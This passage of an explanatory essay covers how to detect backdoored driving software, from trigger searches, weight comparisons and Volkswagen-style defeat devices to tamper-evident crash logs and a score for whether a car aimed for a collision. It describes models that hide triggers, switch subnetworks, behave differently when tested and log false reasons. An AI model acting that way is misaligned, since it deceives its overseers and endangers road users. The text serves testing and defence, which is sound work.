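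A developer can also look for triggers while the car is driving. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) presents a method built for software that locates objects in images, which is closer to a car's perception than software that classifies whole photographs. On one common object-detection model, the method averaged 0.877 on a score that combines missed triggers and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Two earlier methods scored 0.665 and 0.511.

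False alarms would be a problem on the road. If a car checked ten images a second and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise 360 false alarms an hour. It couldn't brake for each one, so the developer would probably have to require several alarms in a row before braking. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 metres for every second it waits.

### Searching for the trigger itself

A tester can search for a trigger instead of waiting for one to appear. In trigger inversion, the tester looks for a small change to the input that switches the model's output, such as an object that turns "brake" into "accelerate" when added to a scene. The change has to work in many different scenes, because a change tailored to a single image can often fool even a clean model. The tester can then confirm a candidate with a counterfactual test.

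Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew larger. It needs a lot of computing power. *DeBackdoor* (2025) adapts the method for a tester who has only one model, little data and no known example of the trigger, roughly the position of an outside assessor.

A tester can check a large number of possible triggers with relatively few simulated scenes, because each scene tests many at once. Suppose the tester lists 100 details that a scene can include or leave out, such as a wet road or a rider in yellow, and the trigger is a particular combination of three details, each either present or absent. There are about 1.3 million such combinations. If the simulator decides each detail by a coin toss, any given combination appears in one scene in eight on average, and 128 scenes have a 95% chance of covering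 all 1.3 million. For triggers that depend on ten details, the tester would need about 41,000 scenes for the same chance of covering every combination, which is still feasible in a simulator.

The calculation covers only the details on the list, though. A tester who didn't think of yellow clothing wouldn't generate scenes that include it, and finding a trigger that depends on exact speeds and distances would take a much finer search. Each scene must also give the car a chance to carry out the planted action, or the tester may test the trigger without noticing it.

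Conditions that resemble the trigger sometimes set off the dangerous behaviour too, so a search could find something suspicious without finding the exact trigger. In BadDreamer, a rider in blue set it off in 24.6% of scenes and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. But Chen and colleagues trained their car to ignore patterns similar to its trigger, and with those it failed on at most 13% of trips, no worse than ordinary driving on the harder roads. A tester therefore can't count on a similar condition to give a warning.

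Searching directly for crashes can also fail. In the cruise-control study, researchers tested two tampered controllers with Acero, an automated tool that searches for manoeuvres by another vehicle that make the tested car crash. It ran for more than 15 hours on each controller. In 30 runs per controller, it found one crash for one and none for the other, although the real trigger caused crashes in up to 100% of simulated runs. Acero always chose the manoeuvre that brought a collision closest at that moment, but this trigger required the danger to recede for a while first. Testers should therefore use several search methods, including some that look many seconds ahead.

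With cruise control, engineers can partly replace the search by calculating how strongly the controller amplifies disturbances at every frequency and comparing the peak with that of a clean controller. In one tampered controller, the peak was 14.31 decibels, roughly a fivefold amplification. Penalising large settings during tuning, a standard precaution, did not reduce it. Burbano and colleagues also developed a design method that guarantees the peak stays below a chosen limit, as long as the data tampering stays within an assumed size. That guarantee applies to a simple controller, and there is nothing similar in these studies for a whole driving network.

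Testing takes many times more work when a network switches between subnetworks. Oygenblik and colleagues estimate that a tester would have to check 66 subnetworks on average before finding one that reveals the trigger, and an average of 250 in the hardest case. To have a 95% chance of finding one in the hardest case, the tester would need to check about 750. A carmaker could probably run a few hundred checks if each one were reliable, although Georgia Tech's announcement says the added work makes detection infeasible. It would take less work to log which subnetworks the car uses on the road and check all of those.

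Any search method needs a positive control. A separate team plants harmless triggers in copies of the model, such as one that makes a simulated car flash its lights, and the testers try to find them without knowing what they are. A clean result on the real model is useful evidence if the testers found 18 out of 20 planted triggers, but very weak evidence if they found only three. Even a high detection rate applies only to triggers like the ones the team thought of.

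### Comparing with a clean model

A tester may be able to spot a tampered model without finding its trigger, by comparing it with models known to be clean. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) does this for language models by comparing their weights, the numbers a network learns in training. The method flagged every model with a planted trigger. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, because their training had used a different learning rate, the setting that controls how much the network changes at each step. Once corrected for this difference, it flagged none of the six.

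Zero false alarms out of six is encouraging but weak evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as 39%. TrojAI ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. In one of its rounds, the best detector scored 0.992, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, and that a method built for images often failed on language. Weight comparisons also became less effective as models grew. A good score on a photo classifier therefore may not carry over to a large driving model.

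Results for object detectors show that accuracy depends heavily on matching the method to the system. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that its method correctly classified 96.3% of models as backdoored or clean, on average, in each of two main settings. An earlier method got 50% in the same tests, which is no better than chance.

A detector that is 96% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when planted triggers are rare. Suppose one supplied model in 1,000 contains a trigger, and the detector catches 96% of those and wrongly flags 4% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 96 that have triggers and 3,996 that don't, so only about 2% of its alarms would be right. An alarm is therefore a good reason to begin the expensive search for a trigger, but not enough to accuse a supplier.

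Some false alarms reveal real weaknesses. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns without any tampering, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit one much like a planted trigger. If a driving model accelerates whenever it sees a certain advertisement, the developer needs to fix it whether or not anyone intended it, though only sabotage calls for an investigation of the people involved.

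Where no clean copy exists, the tester can compare behaviour instead of weights. The developer independently trains a second model and runs both through the same recorded drives, and engineers review the scenes where the two disagree most about braking or steering. The models must not share a dataset or a ready-made starting model, or both may have learned the same trigger and respond to it the same way. The comparison can reveal a trigger only if it appears in the recordings. Reese and colleagues describe a related method, in which the tester trains several "student" models to copy the suspect one and looks for differences between them and the original. This method was among TrojAI's most successful for testers with little data.

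If the evidence points to a trigger, the safest response is to retrain on data that the developer trusts. TrojAI also tried to remove triggers from finished models. Several methods weakened the triggers, but none could guarantee that the model was clean. Retraining has to start from scratch or from a trusted model, because the trigger may survive in any part kept from the suspect one. The new model is a new policy, so the developer has to repeat all the tests. Retraining won't help if the trigger is in the ordinary code around the network, as it was in the best-known real case of vehicle software with a hidden condition.

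### The Volkswagen precedent

For several years up to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software detected official emissions tests and kept pollution low only during them. The company later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. The case did not involve collisions, but it shows that a large manufacturer can put a hidden condition into production vehicles and still have them pass official tests for years.

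Measurements on the road exposed it. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, though both had met it on laboratory rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road as well.

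The measurements showed a discrepancy but not its cause, and Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems. It recalled cars for a software update in December 2014, but regulators in California tested them again and still found high emissions. In September 2015 the company admitted what the software did, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

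Contag and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, then confirmed how the deception worked by analysing the firmware, the software stored in the engine's control unit. The firmware compared the distance driven over time with the known profiles of official tests, and switched the engine out of its cleaner mode when the drive stopped matching. They also built a tool to search for this logic automatically. It flagged a potential defeat device, the legal term for such software, in more than 400 of about 900 firmware versions spanning eight years. In a Fiat Chrysler car, they found a different kind that depended on the time since the engine had started.

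A collision trigger is harder to find than Volkswagen's emissions software for two reasons. Volkswagen's cars polluted too much in most normal driving and met the limits only in the test, so almost any long drive with the right equipment would have revealed the problem. A car with a collision trigger drives well nearly everywhere and badly only in one rare situation. The condition in Volkswagen's software was also a set of explicit comparisons that an analyst could read once they had found it, whereas a neural network could respond to a similar condition without containing any line that states it.

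Comparing test and road behaviour is therefore a good way to catch software that behaves well only during tests. It is little better than ordinary road driving at finding a rare trigger, so the tester still needs the searches described above. Software could also keep a collision trigger switched off whenever it recognised a test. Even a perfect search on a test track would then fail, so the tester needs to deal with test recognition first.

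### Testing a car that may recognise the test

The emissions test was easy to recognise because its speed profile was public and never changed. Testers of automated cars should keep their scenes and schedule secret until the day of the test and vary them each time. TrojAI followed the same principle by evaluating detectors on models the competing teams had never seen. Regulators can publish the kinds of scene a car must handle without publishing the exact scenes.

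Testers should pick a car at random from those in service, because a manufacturer that supplies its own test vehicle could install different software on it, knowingly or not. They should compare the hash of the car's software with that of other cars in service, and repeat the check after the test in case the car received an update in between.

Some clues that a car is being tested are hard to hide from its software, which may detect a diagnostic cable, soft dummies in place of people, or a satellite position in the middle of a test track. Testers can check whether the software responds to these clues by connecting the car's real computer to a bench that feeds it recorded sensor data. They run the same drive twice and change only one clue, such as the satellite position or the presence of the cable. If braking or steering differs by more than it normally does between identical runs, the software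 responds to that clue. They can also set the clock forward on the bench to look for a trigger tied to a date, though they would have to try many dates.

Testers can record how the car behaves on the road without telling the operator which trips they are watching, then recreate some of those situations on the track. Suppose the car leaves cyclists an average of 1.2 metres of space on the street and 1.6 metres in matching track tests. Narrower streets or the dummies' unnatural movements might explain the gap, so the testers should correct for those differences and measure again. If the gap remains, they can use the bench to look for the clue that causes it.

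A change in behaviour can have an innocent explanation. For instance, a car may drive differently when the bench places it in another state, because the traffic rules there are different. The developer should be able to explain each difference, and the testers should check the explanation against the code or with another bench run.

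## What the car must record, and how to keep the record trustworthy

No search for triggers can cover everything, so the car should also keep a record good enough for investigators to judge its behaviour after a crash. For an avoidable collision, the record must show whether the software detected the hazard, whether it had a safer option and, if so, why it rejected that option. Investigators can ask a human driver these questions. When nobody was driving, the only account of the crash could come from the system itself, as SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from an engineering standards body, points out.

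### The fields an investigator needs

To show whether the software detected the hazard, the trace must include the perception software's list of objects, with each object's position, speed and possible labels. Recording only the likeliest label is not enough. If the software rated an object as 55% likely to be a plastic bag and 45% likely to be a child, investigators would see only "plastic bag" and couldn't tell that the car drove at something the software rated almost as likely to be a child. The trace must also include the camera images, because the object list itself could be wrong, by accident or through sabotage.

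The trace needs to include each path the planner considered, the collision risk it predicted for that path, and every term of the path's score. It also needs to include the path the planner chose and the commands sent to the steering, brakes and throttle. If the commands don't match the chosen path, the fault is somewhere after the planner.

Sources other than the planner can change what the car does, so the trace has to show where each command came from. A separate safety monitor may have braked or overridden the planner because it predicted a collision. A remote worker may have answered a query from the car, as in the Austin school bus case, or a person in the driver's seat may have pressed a pedal.

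The last two fields are the version of the driving software and the time, taken from a clock that all the components share. If the camera's clock ran 0.3 seconds ahead of the planner's, the planner's choice could appear in the log before a pedestrian came into view, even though it was actually made afterwards.

### Six seconds before a crash

In another invented case, an automated car is driving at 54 km/h towards a van that has broken down in its lane. The lane to the left is empty. The car holds its speed for five seconds, then brakes hard in the sixth and hits the van at 32 km/h. Four seconds before the impact, the van was 57 metres away, and gentle braking would have stopped the car in 45 metres.

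The same speed and braking data could come from a car that didn't detect the van until the last second, or from one that detected it immediately and whose planner was steering for a collision when the safety monitor applied the brakes.

The scores can separate these explanations. Suppose the planner gives each path points for progress and comfort, then adds the predicted chance of a collision multiplied by a collision weight. Four seconds before the impact, the log might contain any of these three sets of scores:

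| Candidate path | Van missed (collision chance 0%, weight −100) | Van detected, collisions rewarded (98%, weight +10) | Van detected, collisions barely counted (98%, weight −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 8 + 0 = 8 | 8 + 9.8 = 17.8 | 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 |
| Move to the empty lane | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Brake gently | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three planners rank the paths in the same order and choose to stay in the lane, so a log of the ranking alone couldn't tell them apart. The predicted chance of a collision distinguishes the car that failed to detect the van from the other two, and the sign of the collision term distinguishes the collision-seeking car from the reckless one.

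The first column rules out tampering with the planner, but somebody could still have tampered with an earlier stage, as in BadDreamer. If the camera images show the van in plain view, investigators still have to find out why the perception software missed it.

### When there are no scores to log

If an end-to-end network has no path scores, its developer can still record all its inputs, including sensor data, the route and any remote message, and the driving action it outputs. With that record and the exact software version, engineers can rerun the network later and read any of its internal values, so the car doesn't have to store them all.

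If a network draws its plans at random from a learned range, engineers can also see alternatives by having it draw 50 plans for the same moment. If 45 avoid the van, the plan the car followed was unusual, but if all 50 hit it, the policy reliably crashes in that scene. These draws are weaker evidence than a score because they show how strongly training favoured a plan but not why. If a separate scorer picks among the plans, the trace should include its scores too.

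Many networks also produce a list of detected objects for engineers to look at. The part that steers may not use that list, so the presence of a van on the list doesn't prove that the van affected the path.

A vision-language-action model can log its reasons in words, but investigators should treat them only as a lead to check, because even reasons that match the car's motion may not be the real ones. A model that missed a van might log "Road clear, keeping lane", and somebody could train a tampered model to log the same words before a deliberate collision. The text is most useful when it conflicts with other fields. If it describes a clear road while the object list contains a van at 98% confidence, the developer needs to explain the mismatch.

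### What the rules require in late 2026

Most cars already have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. A US regulation, Part 563, sets out what these recorders must save. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), the recorders are mainly meant to show how the vehicle was moving, through data such as speed, braking and throttle position.

Part 563 originally required five seconds of data before a crash, at two samples a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, but manufacturers objected that recorders would need more memory and backup power. In May 2026 the agency gave them more time, so a quarter of a large manufacturer's vehicles must comply from September 2028 and all of them from September 2031. Part 563 covers vehicles that have a recorder but doesn't require one, though NHTSA cites a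 campaign group's estimate that more than 99% of vehicles have one.

The longer recording will help with crashes that begin several seconds before the impact, for example at a junction. It would not help in the van example, because 200 speed readings fit all three explanations as well as ten do.

The UN rules from June 2026 go further by requiring automated vehicles to have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), as UN News (2026) reports. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, describes two kinds of data: a list of time-stamped events, such as somebody switching the system on or off, and a continuous recording of the vehicle's motion and sensor information around triggers such as collisions. In April 2026 the expert group agreed to require camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it, according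 to GlobalAutoRegs' *Correction to the DSSAD annex in the draft UNR submission* (2026).

These rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent out notice of the regulation on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. Until then, the UN's recorder requirement for automated driving is the one in an older regulation on automated lane keeping, Regulation 157 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

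China's recorder standard has applied since 1 January 2026. *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), from China's State Administration for Market Regulation, allows cars and light vans to use either a Type I recorder, which saves particular events, or a Type II recorder, which records continuously. It requires Type II for buses and heavier lorries. An earlier consultation draft, *Intelligent and connected vehicle*, from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, lists each data field, though the final standard may differ in detail.

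| Field needed | What the Chinese draft requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived objects | Position, speed and likeliest label for up to nine objects, mostly ten times a second | Confidence and the less likely labels |
| Camera images | At least four a second | Little, for most crashes |
| Candidate paths and scores | Nothing | All of it |
| Chosen action and commands | The steering and the speed or acceleration that the system requested, four times a second | The full planned path |
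| Safety-monitor interventions | No separate field | Whether the planner or the monitor braked |
| Remote commands | No separate field | The message, its sender and its time |
| Driver inputs | Pedals, steering, seat belt and ability to take over, if the system relies on a driver | Little |
| Software version | The recorder's own version | The driving software's version |
| Time | To the nearest second, at the start of an event | A finer shared clock |

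This is much more useful than a record of speed and braking alone. In the van example, the object list would show whether the software had detected the van, so an investigator could tell the first explanation from the other two. The investigator could not use the same data to tell the reckless car from the collision-seeking one.

A Type I recorder could also miss a failed attempt to cause a collision. It saves a detailed recording only when there is an impact or the driving system requests braking harder than 5 metres per second squared. A car that steered at a cyclist and narrowly missed without braking would leave no detailed recording.

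Governments may soon have a chance to close some of these gaps. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial list of Chinese rules, seven governments including China, the EU and the United States asked in November 2026 for a mandate to prepare amendments to the UN rules, and they aim to have first drafts by January 2028. A sensible request would be to add the terms of each path's score to the recorder's fields.

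NHTSA also issued a crash-reporting order in 2021 and amended it in 2025. Companies must report certain crashes if the automated or driver-assistance system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. They must submit a form describing the crash, but the order doesn't require the car to record anything in particular. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the software version and the written account of the crash out of the public copy.

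### Companies that controlled the evidence

In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and ordered it to pay more than $200 million. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025), drawing on the news site Electrek's reading of the trial transcripts, reports that within about three minutes of the crash the car uploaded a snapshot with video and vehicle data to Tesla's servers, then deleted its own copy.

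When the police asked for data, a Tesla lawyer told the investigator what to write in the request. The company then sent call logs and the owner's manual but left out the snapshot. It later told the victims' side that the snapshot did not exist, and admitted having it only after forensic experts found traces of the upload on the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding the data on purpose.

The recorder in this case worked well, but the only complete copy of its data belonged to the company with the most to lose from it. The Chinese draft could allow something similar. When a Type I recorder's memory is full of protected crash records, it is allowed to erase them once the manufacturer has stored them on its own servers. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, guidance from China's Supreme People's Court from September 2026 now lets judges order a company to hand over true and complete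 driving records when they are needed to establish the cause of a crash.

The second dispute concerns two Teslas that stopped in the middle of freeways in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both crashes were fatal. According to TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes*, Electrek matched the crashes to redacted reports that Tesla had filed. Those reports suggest that driver assistance was engaged within 30 seconds of each impact.

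That doesn't establish whether the software or the driver stopped the car. The software might have braked for an object that wasn't there, or because the driver had stopped responding. The brake pedal data, the deceleration the software requested and the object list for the preceding minute would probably show which of these happened. These were driver-assistance systems, which many recorder rules for automated driving don't cover. From January 2027, China will require driver-assistance systems to record data too, under a standard described in AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

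Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, had data on a collision but told regulators only part of what it showed. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. A bystander might well have thought this was deliberate. Engineers hired by Cruise concluded that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and had not detected that she was under the car.

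Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company agreed to a $1.5 million penalty in a 2024 consent order with the agency, and later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. Direct access to the recording would have let NHTSA check the reports itself, whereas a better recorder would not have prevented the omission.

### Making changes and deletions visible

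A car can protect its log with chained hashes. It computes the hash of each new entry from the entry's contents together with the previous hash:

hash *n* = H(entry *n*, hash *n* − 1)

If somebody alters entry 400, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it, so anyone who knows a later hash can detect the change. The car should also sign the log with a secret key stored in a tamper-resistant chip. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the entries came from that car.

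If the company controls the key, it could defeat both measures by rewriting the whole log, recomputing every hash and signing the result. To prevent this, the car can send its latest hash once a minute to an outside body, such as a regulator or an insurer. A typical hash is 32 bytes long, so this takes about 46 kilobytes per car per day, or 184 megabytes for a fleet of 4,000. The car should also send a hash as soon as its sensors register an impact, because otherwise the company could alter the last few seconds of the log, which matter most.

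With such a system in Florida, the police would have known from the first day that a record existed. They would not have had the record itself, because nobody can reconstruct a log from its hash. For crashes, the outside body therefore needs a full copy of the log. The car can encrypt the copy before sending it, and a court can hold the key, so the outside body cannot read the file it stores.

Outsiders may also tamper with the log. In comments that NHTSA summarises, a group within the engineering association IEEE warned that third parties could use a car's diagnostic port to delete or copy crash data. The standard in IEEE (2023) includes a lock for that port, but a lock that only the manufacturer can open would also keep out independent investigators. The UN's guidance, as described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, requires an interface that follows a publicly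 available standard. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed that manufacturers either use a common interface or give third parties a way to extract the data.

How long to keep the data depends on what happened. The Chinese draft requires Type II recorders to hold at least eight hours of driving, so a taxi that runs 16 hours a day could overwrite its morning trips by the evening. If a passenger waits until the next day to report a strange swerve, the recording may be gone. Operators should let passengers and remote staff flag a trip so that its recording is saved. Crash records need to be kept for years, since the verdict in the Florida case came six years after the crash.

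### Replaying the logged software

Tampered software can write false scores into a log even if the log is signed and chained. The best check is to feed the recorded inputs to the same software and see whether it makes the same decisions.

To be able to replay a crash, the developer has to keep every released version of the software, including the network's weights, for as long as it keeps the crash records. The log should contain the hash of the version the car was running, so that nobody can substitute a better-behaved one. Replay also requires the map, the sensor calibration, any remote messages, the starting values for random choices and whatever the software had in memory from earlier frames. Some chips add numbers in a varying order, which changes the last digits of the result, so the developer should either fix the order or state in advance how much variation is normal.

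Investigators should replay at least the last minute, not just the crash. At ten decisions a second, that gives them 600 to compare with the log. If the replay matches the first 560 and differs on the last 40, either an input is missing or somebody has changed the log or the software. A successful replay shows that the log accurately records what the software did. Investigators can then change details of the scene to find out the software's objective.

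### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

A detailed trace contains information about people who never agreed to be recorded. The cameras film pedestrians, and the location data show where passengers live and whom they visit. An anonymous commenter told NHTSA that longer recordings should come with clear limits on third-party access. The UN regulation on ordinary event data recorders, which EUR-Lex reproduces, avoids part of the problem by leaving the vehicle's identity, its location, and the date and time of the crash out of the recorded data.

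Investigators need some of those details to determine whether a crash was deliberate. Without the date, they can't look for a trigger tied to a date or match the crash to a remote command. It is better to record the details and restrict who can read them, as the UN guidance for automated vehicles does with timestamps. The car can keep routine recordings encrypted on board until it overwrites them, and it needs to save a lasting copy only after a crash or a flagged trip.

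US law gives control of event recorder data to the vehicle's owner or lessee. This protects a person who drives their own car. But a robotaxi's owner is usually the company that operates it, so the rule can leave an injured passenger or pedestrian having to get the data from the company under investigation. Lawmakers could fix this by giving injured people a right to the record of their own crash.

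Developers also argue that path scores would reveal how their planners work. This is a fair reason to keep the scores confidential, but the car should still record them. NHTSA already accepts confidential submissions, in which the company sends the agency a full version and a second version with the secrets removed for the public file. The hashes that an outside body holds reveal nothing about the design.

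CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns that excessive data requirements would raise storage bills and complicate vehicle design. CLEPA represents European car-parts suppliers, who would have to build the recorders. Storing raw data from every sensor would be expensive, but the planner's scores for possible paths take up little space. If the planner scores 50 paths ten times a second and records 40 four-byte numbers for each, it produces 288 megabytes an hour. One video stream at 5 megabits a second produces about eight times as much.

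### Patterns across a fleet

Even a complete trace of one crash may be ambiguous, especially if the car uses an end-to-end network. Records from a whole fleet can show an excess of avoidable collisions that no single crash would reveal. The new UN rules rely heavily on such monitoring. UN News reports that manufacturers must continuously track and report how their vehicles perform on the road. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) treats both performance monitoring and incident investigation as purposes of the recorder.

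Suppose a fleet's earlier software releases averaged four avoidable collisions per 14 million miles, and a new release has 12 over the same distance. Each of the 12 has a plausible innocent explanation, such as glare or another driver's late lane change. But if the true rate were still four, 12 or more would occur by chance only about once in 1,100 times. Something has probably changed, though it could be the software, the season or the streets.

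An ordinary defect could also cause such an excess, so the analyst next looks at what the crashes have in common. For example, five of the 12 might have happened in the first hour after the car downloaded a new map, although the fleet does only 10% of its driving in that hour. If new maps had no effect on crashes, the chance of five or more would be about one in 230. This pattern is weaker evidence of a hidden condition if the analyst has checked many details, because someone who checks 200 should expect to find about one coincidence of this size.

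The analyst can test the idea on data that wasn't used to form it, such as records of near misses. Near misses are far more common than crashes, but a recorder that saves only crashes and hard braking will omit many of them. It also provides no sample of ordinary driving, so nobody could calculate the 10%. Each car should therefore save a short recording whenever it passes unusually close to somebody, and a few more at random moments every day. If near misses are also several times more common in the hour after a map download, the developer should stop the downloads and replay those trips with the old map.

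## Judging after a crash whether the software aimed for it

After investigators have replayed a crash and know the log is accurate, they still have to work out what the software was aiming for. The main way is to ask counterfactual questions. Lawyers put similar questions to human drivers, because the law treats a deliberate crash very differently from a careless one.

### Four grades of fault

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many US states have used in writing their criminal laws, divides guilty states of mind into four levels. People act purposely if they want to cause the harm, and knowingly if they are practically certain they will cause it. They act recklessly if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignore it, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not.

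A driver who steers at a pedestrian out of hatred acts purposely. One who drives through a crowd to escape the police may not want to hurt anyone, but knows that someone will be hurt. A driver who races through a busy crossing, hoping everyone will jump clear, is reckless, and one who fails to notice the crossing may be negligent.

Criminal punishment is usually more severe for intentional harm than for careless harm. Intent matters less in a civil claim for compensation, because a careless driver also has to pay. But a US court may add punitive damages for a deliberate act, and liability insurance usually excludes harm that the insured person intended.

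The legal grades of fault were written for people and don't exactly match the categories engineers use. A planner that predicts a 98% chance of hitting a van and gives that almost no weight is reckless in the engineering sense. A human driver who was that certain and carried on would probably have acted knowingly, which is more serious. Investigators should therefore report the probability the software predicted, not just call the car reckless.

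### A score between avoiding and seeking

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) compares the car with two imaginary cars in the same situation, one following the policy most likely to cause the collision and the other following the policy least likely to cause it.

To make the comparison, investigators need a model of the scene that lists every possible situation, every action the car could take, and the probability of each situation that could follow. A program called a model checker then calculates the chance of a collision from any given moment under the most dangerous policy, P(max), under the safest policy, P(min), and under the car's own policy, P(car). Two measures follow from these:

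scope of agency = P(max) − P(min)

intention quotient = (P(car) − P(min)) / (P(max) − P(min))

The scope of agency measures how much the car's choices could affect the outcome. If it is close to zero, the collision was about equally likely whatever the car did. The intention quotient rates the car's own policy on a scale from 0, the safest possible policy, to 1, the most dangerous possible.

In this invented example, a car is about to hit a pedestrian:

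| Time before impact | P(max) | P(min) | P(car) | Scope of agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 seconds | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 1 second | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

To get one score for the whole crash, the method weights each quotient by the scope of agency at that moment:

(0.90 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 1.00) / (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.10) = 0.79

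A plain average would give 0.85, because it weights the last second, when the car could hardly change anything, the same as the first.

In their experiments, the researchers required an average scope of agency of at least 0.5 before giving any verdict. They then treated a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence that the car intended the collision, a quotient of 0.25 or less as evidence that it did not, and anything in between as inconclusive. The car in the table has an average scope of 0.53 and a quotient of 0.79, which would count as evidence of intent.

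### The pedestrian behind the truck

The researchers tried this on a simulated street where a car hits a pedestrian near a crossing. A parked truck blocked the car's view and the road was slippery. The car could brake, accelerate or coast, at speeds of up to 5 metres per second. The model contained about 120,000 situations. They excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Otherwise the safest policy might have been to stay parked, which would make any normal driver look dangerous by comparison.

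The car's intention quotient was 0.73, just below the threshold for intent. Its scope of agency was only 0.18, meaning that the most dangerous policy was on average 18 percentage points more likely to hit the pedestrian than the safest one. The crash was therefore weak evidence about the car's aim, and the result was inconclusive.

The researchers then added counterfactual scenes, five at a time. Each scene kept the recorded movements of the car and the pedestrian but changed other conditions, such as how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was, or whether the truck blocked the view. With the original crash and 20 variations, the scope of agency reached 0.50 and the quotient 0.84, enough under this method to count as evidence that the car had intended to hit the pedestrian. The calculation took about five minutes on an ordinary computer.

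A defence lawyer would probably object that the method keeps adding scenes until it reaches a verdict or a preset limit, and that 0.50 is exactly the threshold. Whoever decides when to stop can influence the result. In a real investigation, both sides should agree on the number of scenes and the range of changes before anyone calculates a score.

### What a middle score means

A comparison of three cars in the same crash gave scores of 0.86, 0.53 and 0.14. The first was the car from the pedestrian case, whose earlier score of 0.84 was an average over several runs. The result for the second was still inconclusive after 100 traces, even though its scope of agency was 0.64, so more scenes would probably not have helped.

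Cano Córdoba (2025) explains in the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* how the three cars worked. The first drove to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, the second ignored where the pedestrian was, and the third drove cautiously. The scores therefore put the cars in the right order, with the reckless second car in the middle. A car that ignores the pedestrian will sometimes act like a collision-seeking car and sometimes like a careful one, so its score ends up near the middle.

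An overall score of 0.53 is an average across scenes, not a 53% chance that the car meant to hit somebody. It doesn't prove recklessness either, because the car may behave very differently in different scenes. Suppose a car scores 0.95 in scenes with cyclists and 0.11 in equally many scenes with pedestrians, all with the same scope of agency. Its overall score is 0.53, but it seeks collisions with cyclists. Investigators should therefore look at the scores for individual scenes and check what the car does when nobody is within reach. Cano Córdoba expects a car that intends harm to wait until the pedestrian is vulnerable, and a reckless one to drive the same way regardless.

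### Where the score can mislead

A high score can come from a harmless goal that happens to favour the same actions. If a pedestrian is about to step onto a crossing, accelerating may be both the fastest way to the destination and the most likely way to hit them. A car rewarded only for speed could score close to 1 in that scene. Investigators can correct for this by adding scenes in which causing a collision would delay the car, for example by making it slow down and wait for the pedestrian.

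The score also doesn't account for how the software perceived its surroundings. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car whose perception confuses the numbers 30 and 80 on speed-limit signs. In a 30 km/h zone, the car accelerates to 80, and the method finds evidence that it intends to speed, although the car is following the limit it read. Cano Córdoba defends this result because the fault is systematic and, to other road users, the car behaves exactly like one that speeds on purpose.

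A high score caused by a misread speed limit sign is a good reason to take the car off the road, but a poor basis for accusing its maker of malice. To reduce the risk of a false accusation, investigators can recalculate the score from the scene as the software perceived it, which a good log records. If the software read the sign as 80, driving at 80 would not count as speeding in the new calculation, and the score would fall. A large drop suggests that the fault is in perception.

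An error in the model of the world can change the verdict too. Suppose that on an icy road the safest policy would still have had an 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian, and the most dangerous one 95%. The scope of agency is then 0.15, too low for a verdict. If the investigators' model overestimates the tyres' grip and gives the safest policy only a 30% chance of a collision, the scope rises to 0.65, and the car appears to have had more control over the outcome than it did.

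A real investigation would need a much stricter definition of a collision than the one in the pedestrian experiment. The experiment's formula counts a hit whenever the car and the pedestrian are within five metres of each other along the road or across it. It was probably meant to require both, but even then a car that passed four metres from somebody would count as having hit them.

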